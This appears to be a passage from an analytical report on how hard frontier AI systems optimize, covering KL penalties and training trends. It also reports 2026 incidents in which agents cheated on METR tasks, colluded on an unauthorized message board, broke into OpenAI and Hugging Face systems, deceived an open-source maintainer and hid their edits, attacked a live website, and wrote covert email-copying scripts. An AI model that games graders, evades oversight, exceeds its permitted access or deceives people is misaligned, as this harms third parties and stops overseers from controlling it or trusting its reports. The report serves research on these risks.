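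One model's failure is also weak evidence about how the next will do. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by October 29, 2026, many of them from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs. Epoch AI had complained in September that AI companies disclose little about how they obtain such results, so it is hard for outsiders to tell how much of this progress comes from better models and how much from more search.

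### What a reliable checker changes

In the experiments with learned reward models, each extra sample added another chance of a scoring error. An exact checker removes that risk. Suppose a model writes a correct proof once in 10,000 attempts, and a grader accepts every correct proof but also one in 1,000 wrong ones. If the model keeps trying until the grader accepts a proof, that proof will be correct only about 9 percent of the time. With a checker that never accepts a wrong proof, any accepted proof is correct, and 30,000 attempts will produce one about 95 percent of the time.

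Such reliability takes careful engineering. A model could alter its own copy of the mathematical library, redefine a term so that the conjecture becomes trivial, or add the conjecture as an assumption. The checker that Adamczewski and Bloom used runs where the model cannot reach it. It compares the submitted statement with a trusted copy, allows only Lean's three standard axioms, and rechecks the whole proof from scratch. The GenProg experiment had no such protection, and one of its candidate programs deleted the correct answers.

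Even a perfect proof checker cannot verify that a formal statement captures what mathematicians meant. In an earlier project, an AI agent settled nine of 353 formal statements drawn from Erdős's problems. In one case, whether it had solved the original problem depended on which meaning of "density" Erdős intended. In another, it had settled only a variant, and the main problem is still open.

Exact checking can also rule out good answers. When an OpenAI model resolved another of Erdős's conjectures, its written proof took 18 pages, but the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mostly because Lean's library lacked a result the proof relied on. A model might find such an argument, but the budget could run out before the model formalized it.

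Go and chess programs can search extensively partly because the rules determine exactly who won, so only the estimates made during the game can be wrong. A company that asks an agent to reduce customer complaints has no such rule for judging success, so a wider search may still find a way to reduce complaints without helping customers.

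## What has been observed in frontier AI agents

Evaluators usually score AI agents automatically, and agents can exploit flaws in the scoring program. Since 2025, developers and outside evaluators have published counts of how often agents do this and how often they act outside their assigned task.

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model cheated in 39 of 128 runs (about 30 percent) on a set of AI research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 runs (under 1 percent) on a broader set of software tasks. METR suspected the rates differed because agents could read the whole scoring program in the research tasks. Since the same model's rate varied this much, a cheating rate means little without a description of the tasks.

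### A measurement that depends on how testers count cheating

A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR measures it with more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, on these tasks and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

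The measured time horizon depends heavily on how METR scores these runs.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. The lowest may be too low, because the model might have solved some of the tasks without cheating. The highest is far outside the range the tasks can measure, and METR doubts that the model is much more capable than other leading models. A developer who looked only at the raw score would have seen a figure more than 20 times higher than the one the usual method gives.

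Discarding the cheating runs leaves no data for several of the longer tasks, so every attempt that METR recorded on those tasks involved cheating. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a machine-written summary of an earlier METR study, reports that at least 16 percent of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more involved cheating. Task length alone could account for part of this cheating. An agent with a constant 5 percent chance per hour of trying a forbidden shortcut would try one in 5 percent of one-hour tasks and 34 percent of eight-hour tasks. Longer tasks are usually harder too, which gives an agent more reason to look for a shortcut.

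Exploits like these are common programming tricks, so a model does not have to search far to find them. They resemble those that simple optimizers found in older simulators, and they show that a frontier model can reach exploits often enough to make a measurement useless. METR adds that the wording of prompts and tasks can change how often this happens. It also discloses that OpenAI had to approve its post before publication, but says this did not change its conclusions.

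The earlier METR study covered the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the study concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge. Something similar happened at OpenAI within weeks of the *Progress Report*.

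### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI tested several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. In each task, an agent must use a known flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a secret string. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents instead communicated through unauthorized channels, reached the internet, and broke into systems belonging to OpenAI and to Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI had not applied many of the safeguards it uses in its public products.

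Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

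OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents but did not publish the exact number. If there were at least 20,000, no more than 6 percent used the board and no more than 3.5 percent joined the attack. Most of the other agents apparently never came across the board, so these low rates do not mean that they refused. Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and more than 90 percent of them joined the attack.

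The agents on the board were also an unusual group. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed there. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as a solved one. Many of the unsolved tasks were unintentionally impossible to solve in the way the test's designers had planned.

A behavior that is rare in each agent can still become common when many agents run at once. If each of 20,000 agents had a one-in-10,000 chance of starting a message board, at least one would do so about 86 percent of the time, and the others would only have to find it. The real chance was probably higher, because agents had already set up similar boards during training in May. A penalty that keeps a behavior rare in each agent gives limited protection if one agent can pass the behavior on to hundreds of others.

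The board also let agents continue from the notes of others that had run out of time, much as an evolutionary search continues from its best candidates. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability could not have reached alone. Together, the agents therefore searched much more widely than any single run would suggest.

### What the agents were trying to get

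The first accounts of the incident described agents looking for answers to a test. Fortune (2026) also quoted a Hugging Face employee, who had helped write the company's technical review, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Wijk and colleagues found a somewhat different aim. They had AI agents classify the written reasoning of the 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment. An agent could have several reasons.

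| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of other agents' work | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| Assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target software | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

GPT-5.6 Sol classified the main reason as understanding the scorer for about 60 percent of the agents, and as finding solutions or records for about 30 percent. The model had itself taken part in the incident, and Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check its classifications carefully. They also say the two reasons were often hard to tell apart. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions, which it calls a primary driver of the incident.

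According to both accounts, the agents were pursuing a passing score on an ordinary test. They maximized it poorly. Within hours, agents had worked out how to produce the correct secret strings without solving the tasks as intended, and the scorer OpenAI used would have accepted them. But the agents had read a published description of ExploitGym, and they expected the scorer to also check their method. They spent days trying to get around a check that did not exist, and OpenAI says this did not improve their scores.

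An argmax search over the real scoring rule would have submitted the strings and stopped. Because the agents were mistaken about the scorer, they did more harm than they would have by cheating successfully. This is a problem for the argument that imperfect optimizers are safer because they miss the highest score, since a system can do serious damage while pursuing a score it never reaches.

The incident is also relevant to whether training produces systems that seek reward. The agents fit Turner's definition of a reward optimizer fairly closely, because many worked for days to get a pass on tasks they considered impossible. However, an agent given an impossible task cannot succeed honestly, so the incident does not show whether it would choose reward over completing a task it could do.

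Some agents also gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for others. One reasoned that its chance might already be "near zero" and that sacrificing itself was rational. A system concerned only with its own score would have had little reason to help. OpenAI trains some models to work in teams and thinks the unauthorized cooperation began as a generalization of that training.

The agents often recognized that they were breaking the rules. One noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few withdrew from the attack, and one agent talked another out of emailing a real person under false pretenses. But the investigators searched about 1,300 transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, none of which did.

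The skeptic in the LessWrong debate expected an agent's trained values to steer it away from plans it recognized as bad. This happened in some cases, but Wijk and colleagues conclude that ethical concerns rarely limited what the agents did.

### Nineteen actions in 122 runs

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found similar behavior in its own evaluations. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in July 2026, in which seven models worked on cybersecurity challenges in simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet that targeted real people or organizations.

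| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The rate was about 21 percent for Mythos 5 and 3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures are less precise than the number of runs suggests, because the runs were not fully independent. One agent left instructions and accounts online, which later agents found and used. AISI says most of the 19 actions came from a single sustained effort by one agent. For the other five models, even 44 independent runs without an incident would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 7 percent.

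In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. When someone questioned the proposal publicly, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

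AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, which made the behavior possible. Some prompts contained errors that led agents to believe the challenge had no solution within the rules. AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to stay off the live internet. It cannot be sure when the agents understood they were dealing with real people.

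However, some agents behaved this way even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge as intended, so impossible tasks cannot be the whole explanation. These cases also do not look like the result of comparing all possible plans. Deceiving a project's maintainer is a well-documented method of attack, and it was much less direct than the intended solution.

### Two cases from the autumn

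In October 2026, a research company called Trajectory Labs deliberately gave agents an impossible task. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian-language account, says the company asked them for the official answers to math problems that did not exist and repeatedly ordered them never to stop or give up.

About 40 agents then probed the live website of Epoch AI, which runs the math test, and looked for confidential data. Some posed as Epoch AI staff. After the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the site, some agents noticed the switch and went back to the real one, so at least some had not mistaken the real site for part of a simulation. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this.

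The agents' instructions do not fully explain what they did, because nobody had told them to attack a website. But they had been told never to give up, which ruled out the only acceptable response to an impossible task. The case is therefore better evidence of what agents can do under pressure than of how often they would do it in normal use.

Another case is harder to explain as the pursuit of a score. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, OpenAI disclosed on November 18 that one of its agents had written scripts that would secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorized recipient. The agent wrote them after its context, the text it had been working from, was reset, and it never ran them.

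OpenAI suspects that the behavior came from training models to resist prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent will read. If so, training meant to make the model safer taught it something harmful that nobody had rewarded on purpose.

### Competing explanations

Stuart Russell, whose remark about extreme values opened this debate, said in November 2026 that "significant loss of control events" were already happening. The year's incidents match much of what the extreme-optimizer argument predicts. Agents tampered with tests, deceived people and ignored limits because it seemed to help with a narrow goal. In Wijk and colleagues' sample, 66 of 100 agents sought infrastructure or credentials that could serve many purposes, which is power-seeking in Turner and Tadepalli's sense.

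The incidents do not show agents finding the best possible plan or anything close to it. Agents on the message board got in each other's way and acted on false theories about the scorer. No one reported a strange, superhuman solution like the microscopic smiley faces in Yudkowsky's example. The evidence supports the claim that a capable planner can cause harm while pursuing a narrow score, but gives less support to the stronger claim that it pushes outcomes to their extremes.

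Badly specified tasks could instead explain these cases, most of which involved impossible tasks, faulty prompts or missing safeguards. OpenAI built a new test of how often a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym, and found that using the instructions and software from its public chatbot could reduce the rate by a factor of more than 100. This is strong evidence that the July rates do not apply to ordinary use. But if the rate fell from 1 percent to 0.01 percent, a million such runs would still produce about 100 cases.

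The agents understood that OpenAI wanted them to use only the named flaw. The ExploitGym instructions stated this rule, and the agents discussed it at length while looking for ways around it. The tasks were poorly specified in that they gave the agents no rewarded way to stop. OpenAI has since begun training models to report broken tasks or stop safely, and has paused some of its other training.

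OpenAI also reports evidence that the habit of cheating came from training. In one training run that contributed to the research model, agents grew more likely to search for hidden files, inspect system settings and probe the limits of their tools. Some of this earned reward, so training reinforced it. Unauthorized communication between agents also became more common during the run. These changes fit the local picture of training, in which small updates strengthen whatever behavior has just earned reward. They also fit the Anthropic experiment in which a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to misbehave elsewhere.

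OpenAI says only that this reinforcement "may have contributed" to the incident. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how the behavior arose in training. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to find out whether such behavior can be traced to particular reinforcement learning runs. A direct test would be to repeat a run without the tasks that rewarded cheating, then give the original and retrained models the same impossible tasks. If both cheated equally often, flawed training tasks would be a less likely cause.

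Learned habits and wide search can also combine. OpenAI says that the agents behind the incident used an extremely large amount of reasoning, and that some pursued riskier strategies as they reasoned for longer. Training could have made cheating a familiar option through small, local weight updates, and a long search at run time could then have extended it to actions far from any that occurred in training.

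Many agent failures come from carelessness, with no sign of cheating or of strong optimization for anything. Head Topics' *本番DB削除、単位違いの送金……AIエージェントの“やらかし”108件の再現性をテスト*, a Japanese-language article, describes a study in which researchers at Texas A&M University rebuilt 108 reported agent accidents offline. They reproduced the original damage in 96, though for some they had to adjust the setup or use older or weaker models. In 62 of the 108 cases, there was no attacker, and agents doing their assigned work overlooked ordinary hazards, such as a test system that shared a database with the live one, or a payment in the wrong units. Repeating a rule in the user's instructions prevented only a minority of the damage.

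Outsiders can rarely tell which explanation fits a given case. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* describes Manifold Security's list of 59 public incidents between July 2025 and September 2026. Only 24 percent of the disclosures fully explained the root cause, and 12 percent identified the exact model and version. Outsiders also can't calculate an incident rate from the list, because companies do not publish how many agent runs ended without an incident.

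## Trends in how hard frontier systems are optimized

OpenAI's agents picked up some of their cheating habits in reinforcement learning, and some took greater risks as they reasoned for longer. If developers keep increasing both training and reasoning, later systems may reach stranger outcomes. Optimization pressure is hard to measure for a whole frontier system, but its inputs are easier to track: how closely the system is tied to the reference policy, how much computing power is used for reinforcement learning and for each task, how many agents run in parallel, and how long the tasks are.

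### Why DAPO dropped the KL penalty

Developers of early chatbots used a KL penalty because they wanted to improve how a model behaved while leaving it otherwise much the same. Reasoning models are meant to change more. *DAPO* (2025), a training method from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, leaves the penalty out. The researchers considered the restriction unnecessary because a model that learns to write long chains of reasoning moves far from its starting point anyway.

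The penalty can therefore get in the way of a change that developers want, but some of the other changes it limits may be harmful. The researchers reduced the risk of harmful changes in a different way, by replacing the reward model with a program that compares the final answer with the correct one. They also rewrote the math problems so that every answer was a whole number, which is easy to check.

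DAPO reached 50 percent on a 2024 math competition, compared with 30 percent for ordinary GRPO. The researchers attribute the gain to five other changes, so the result doesn't show what removing the penalty did by itself.

DAPO still limits each update with a rule called clipping. Once a token's probability has risen by a set percentage since the model wrote the current batch of answers, the rule removes any incentive to raise it further. With the usual limit of 20 percent, a token with a probability of 1 percent can rise to about 1.2 percent. The researchers found that this held back unlikely tokens too much, so they raised the limit to 28 percent. The limit resets with each batch, so clipping does not cap how far the model moves in total. At the higher limit, a token could go from 1 percent to near certainty in about 19 batches.

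### Why other developers kept it

By contrast, Liao, Xie and colleagues (2025) found in *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* that training easily collapsed without a KL penalty. They were training small models to answer questions about videos of rooms, such as which object is closest to a stool. A penalty with β = 0.0001 fixed the problem, although the researchers think this may be specific to their task.

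A penalty that small hardly changes which policy is best. Raising an answer's probability from one in a million to certainty would reduce the reward by about 0.0014 points, while a correct answer earns 1 point. The penalty probably helped by making training steadier. It did not prevent cheating. When the researchers asked the model to write down its observations before answering, it sometimes left them out. After they added a reward for length, it padded some answers with extra formatting tags.

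The danger of dropping the penalty depends heavily on the grader. In the math experiments in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, dropping the penalty made almost no difference to the larger model when a program checked its answers, and raised the smaller model's accuracy from 44.2 to 52.1 percent. As described earlier, the larger model's accuracy collapsed without the penalty when a language model did the grading. Developers who drop the penalty only for tasks with exact checkers therefore take less risk than those who drop it everywhere.

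Even without reward hacking, a model can lose abilities that the reward does not measure. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes models that first learned math and then trained on conversation. Without a KL penalty, they became much better at conversation and much worse at math. The paper's own penalty preserved considerably more of their math ability with little loss in conversation ability. However, the KL methods it compared took 1.4 to 2.3 times as long as plain GRPO on the first training step, which gives developers a financial reason to skip them.

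Part of the penalty's bad reputation may come from a flaw in how programs estimate it. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, the common version pushes the model toward each sampled token with a strength of

β × (reference probability/current probability − 1).

If the reference policy gives a token a probability of 10 percent and the current model gives it 0.01 percent, the push is 999 times β. A few rare tokens can therefore cause large changes to the whole model. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a report by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, identifies this problem and corrects the estimate. DeepSeek still found that math training can go better with a weak penalty or none, so the flaw does not fully explain why weakening the penalty can help.

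### Moving the reference policy

Developers can also keep the penalty but move the point from which it measures distance. According to the survey, ordinary training stalls after a few hundred steps because the divergence from a fixed reference policy grows until the penalty outweighs the reward. ProRL, the method for unusually long training discussed earlier, solves this by periodically resetting the reference policy. Each reset returns the divergence to zero, so the model can move away again.

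NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes how researchers trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for about 16,000 GPU-hours over eight runs. They set β, the weight on the penalty for moving away from a reference policy, to 0.0001. When test scores stopped improving or fell sharply, they reset the reference policy to a recent version of the model. By the end, scores had risen by 14.7 percentage points in math and 54.8 on logic puzzles. The researchers think that dropping the penalty suits base models that have had no fine-tuning. Their model could already write coherent reasoning, so they had more reason to keep it near a recent version of itself.

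Resetting the reference policy weakens the penalty and makes it harder to see how far the model has moved. Suppose a behavior starts with a probability of one in a million, and each stage of training multiplies its odds by 30 before a reset. After five stages, its probability is about 96 percent. No stage moves the model more than 1 nat from that stage's reference policy, but the final model is about 13 nats from the original. A developer who monitored only the KL divergence from the current reference policy would miss most of the change.

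The practice extends to larger models. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes periodically replacing the reference policy with the latest version of the model, to balance exploration against stability.

### What the 2026 reports describe

*GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a large Chinese model, removes the KL term from reasoning training "to accelerate RL improvement". It keeps DAPO's limits of 20 and 28 percent on single updates. The last stage of training pulls the model back toward earlier checkpoints to recover skills that later stages had damaged. Those checkpoints had already gone through fine-tuning, and some through reinforcement learning, so this stage preserves what training added as well as what the base model could do.

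DeepSeek went further in this direction. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it trained more than ten specialist models with reinforcement learning, in fields such as math and programming. It then trained a single model to minimize

w₁ × KL(model ‖ specialist 1) + w₂ × KL(model ‖ specialist 2) + …,

where the weights w reflect how important each specialist is. This replaced the final round of reinforcement learning that DeepSeek had used for the previous version.

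This KL term has nearly the opposite effect of the familiar KL penalty, although the formulas look alike. The usual penalty restrains reinforcement learning by keeping the model close to a reference policy from before that training, whereas here the references are themselves products of reinforcement learning, and the KL term trains the model to copy their behavior. If the programming specialist cheated on 30 percent of tests, a model that matched it perfectly would have a KL divergence of zero and would also cheat on 30 percent.

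*On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) proposes another method, which limits how far each update moves from the model that produced the training samples. It is designed for agents whose tasks take so long that the model has changed by the time the results arrive. Here too, the reference point moves as the model trains, so the method does not keep the model close to the original.

These reports cover developers that publish their methods. *DAPO* states in 2025 that OpenAI concealed key details of how it trained its reasoning models, so the published record may not represent the most capable systems.

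Judging by this evidence, the long-term tie to the original model has weakened, especially for reasoning tasks. Of the trends considered here, this one most directly affects how extreme the results can be, because it removes a limit on how likely a rare behavior can become. Models have not necessarily moved far in every respect, however. Shenfeld and colleagues' models stayed fairly close to the base model without any penalty for moving away from it, though nothing guarantees this.

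### More computing power for reinforcement learning

DeepSeek reports that post-training DeepSeek-V3.2 (all training after the model learned to predict text) took more than 10 percent as much computing power as pretraining. The company generated more than 1,800 environments and 85,000 prompts for post-training. It had said that open models were weak on hard tasks because too little computing power went into their post-training.

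Further spending may bring less and less. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to measure how performance grows. An S-shaped curve fitted their results:

performance = start + (ceiling − start)/(1 + (M/C)^B).

C is the computing power used, M is the amount that achieves half the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. For example, if B is 1, a model that starts at 20 percent and has a ceiling of 60 percent reaches 40 percent at M, about 56 percent at 10 times M, and about 59.6 percent at 100 times M. The researchers used such a curve to predict the results of one 100,000 GPU-hour run. Some training methods had higher ceilings than others, while many technical choices mainly changed how quickly a model approached its ceiling.

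A flat performance curve means that further optimization adds little capability, but it is weak evidence that the model has stopped changing. For example, a model's pass rate could stay at 60 percent while the model gradually replaces honest solutions with exploits that pass equally often.

In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord gives another reason to expect diminishing returns. He compared OpenAI's published charts for training and run-time computation, and estimated that reinforcement learning needed about 10,000 times as much computation to match the improvement from 100 times as much at run time. Developers could afford huge increases at first because reinforcement learning was a tiny part of the total cost.

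DeepSeek's figure shows why that period may be ending. If post-training costs 10 percent as much as pretraining, making post-training ten times larger raises the total cost by about 80 percent. A second tenfold increase would multiply that total by 5.5.

Developers were still expanding reinforcement learning in 2026. DeepSeek used it to train every specialist for its new model, and OpenAI planned its largest frontier run so far. This shows that they expected it to be worth the money, but Ord could still be right that much of the progress will come from run-time computation. If he is, more of the optimization will be of a model's plans and less of its weights, and the argument that training only takes small steps will be less reassuring.

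### More reasoning and more agents

Developers have quickly increased the length at which models can reason. In March 2025, DAPO cut off training answers at 20,480 tokens. DeepSeek's 2026 system handles training sequences of a million tokens, about 49 times as long. Its model offers three levels of reasoning effort, the highest of which begins with an instruction to take "no shortcuts" and test its logic against all potential paths and edge cases. In tasks that use tools, the model also keeps all its earlier reasoning, which lets it build on that reasoning for longer.

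Longer reasoning mainly increases capability when it is used to check a calculation or correct a mistake. It also loosens any per-token limit on how far a model diverges from its starting point. An average divergence of 0.001 nats per token adds up to about 20 nats over 20,480 tokens, but 1,000 nats over a million. Most of that might be harmless variation in wording, but the same per-token penalty leaves far more room for an unusual plan.

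Developers also run more agents at once. Anthropic reported about 30,000 parallel agents in September 2026. DeepSeek says one of its clusters manages hundreds of thousands of sandboxes, the isolated environments in which agents run code during training and testing. Neither figure shows how many agents work together on one problem.

Extra agents add little optimization pressure unless they cooperate. Picking the best of 30,000 independent attempts gives a KL divergence of about 9.3 nats, and doubling the number of attempts adds only 0.7. Agents that build on each other's work can apply much more pressure, as the agents in the Hugging Face incident did.

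Adding agents doesn't guarantee that they cooperate well. *SwarmBench* (2026) tests how well a language model can divide a task among subagents, measuring how many run at once and how much time this saves over running them one after another. Kimi-k2.5 ran the most subagents at once but saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. Some subagents wait for others or repeat their work, so the number of agents is a poor measure of how widely a system searches, though having more agents does give rare behaviors more chances to appear.

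### Longer tasks

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of task length. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated that this horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019 (about 3.6-fold per year) and about every 89 days since 2024 (about 17-fold per year). A correction in March 2026 lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent.

METR warns that time-horizon estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The leading models have reached that range, so the trend is hardest to measure for them. Cheating on the tasks adds to the uncertainty, as it did with GPT-5.6 Sol.

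The time horizon measures capability, so a model can have a long one without doing anything extreme, for example by completing a two-day programming task exactly as a good engineer would. Longer tasks matter for extremity because they give an agent more opportunities to meet situations its training didn't cover and more time to combine ordinary steps into an unusual plan. Their outcomes are also harder to grade, because a reviewer has to check days of work.

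### What slows these trends

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that after the Hugging Face incident it had paused for two weeks reinforcement learning intended for deployment. It kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28, according to *Path to Astra*, its account of the preparations for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

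In September, OpenAI again halted some of its work after an agent in a training run got past a filter on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI ended that run and paused other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models.

A short pause has little effect on the speed of progress. If time horizons double every 89 days, stopping all progress for two weeks leaves the horizon about 10 percent shorter than it would have been. A pause could have a much larger effect on how extreme the optimization is if developers use the time to remove tasks that reward cheating or to close routes to the internet. Anthropic's choice to pause only its higher-risk environments suggests that developers can target the training that worries them most.

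Better graders could also offset the weaker tie to the reference policy. GLM-5's developers combine fixed rules, trained reward models and language models that write evaluations. They report that the written evaluations are harder to exploit than the trained reward models but less consistent. They also include answers written by human experts, because training only on a model's own answers tends to make its writing wordy and formulaic.

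DeepSeek uses the same network to write answers and judge them, and trains it in both roles. It reports that this makes the scoring very robust and requires few human judgments. But a network that misses a flaw in writing an answer may miss the same flaw in grading one. Outside checks are most useful for this kind of error, but they take more work as tasks get longer.
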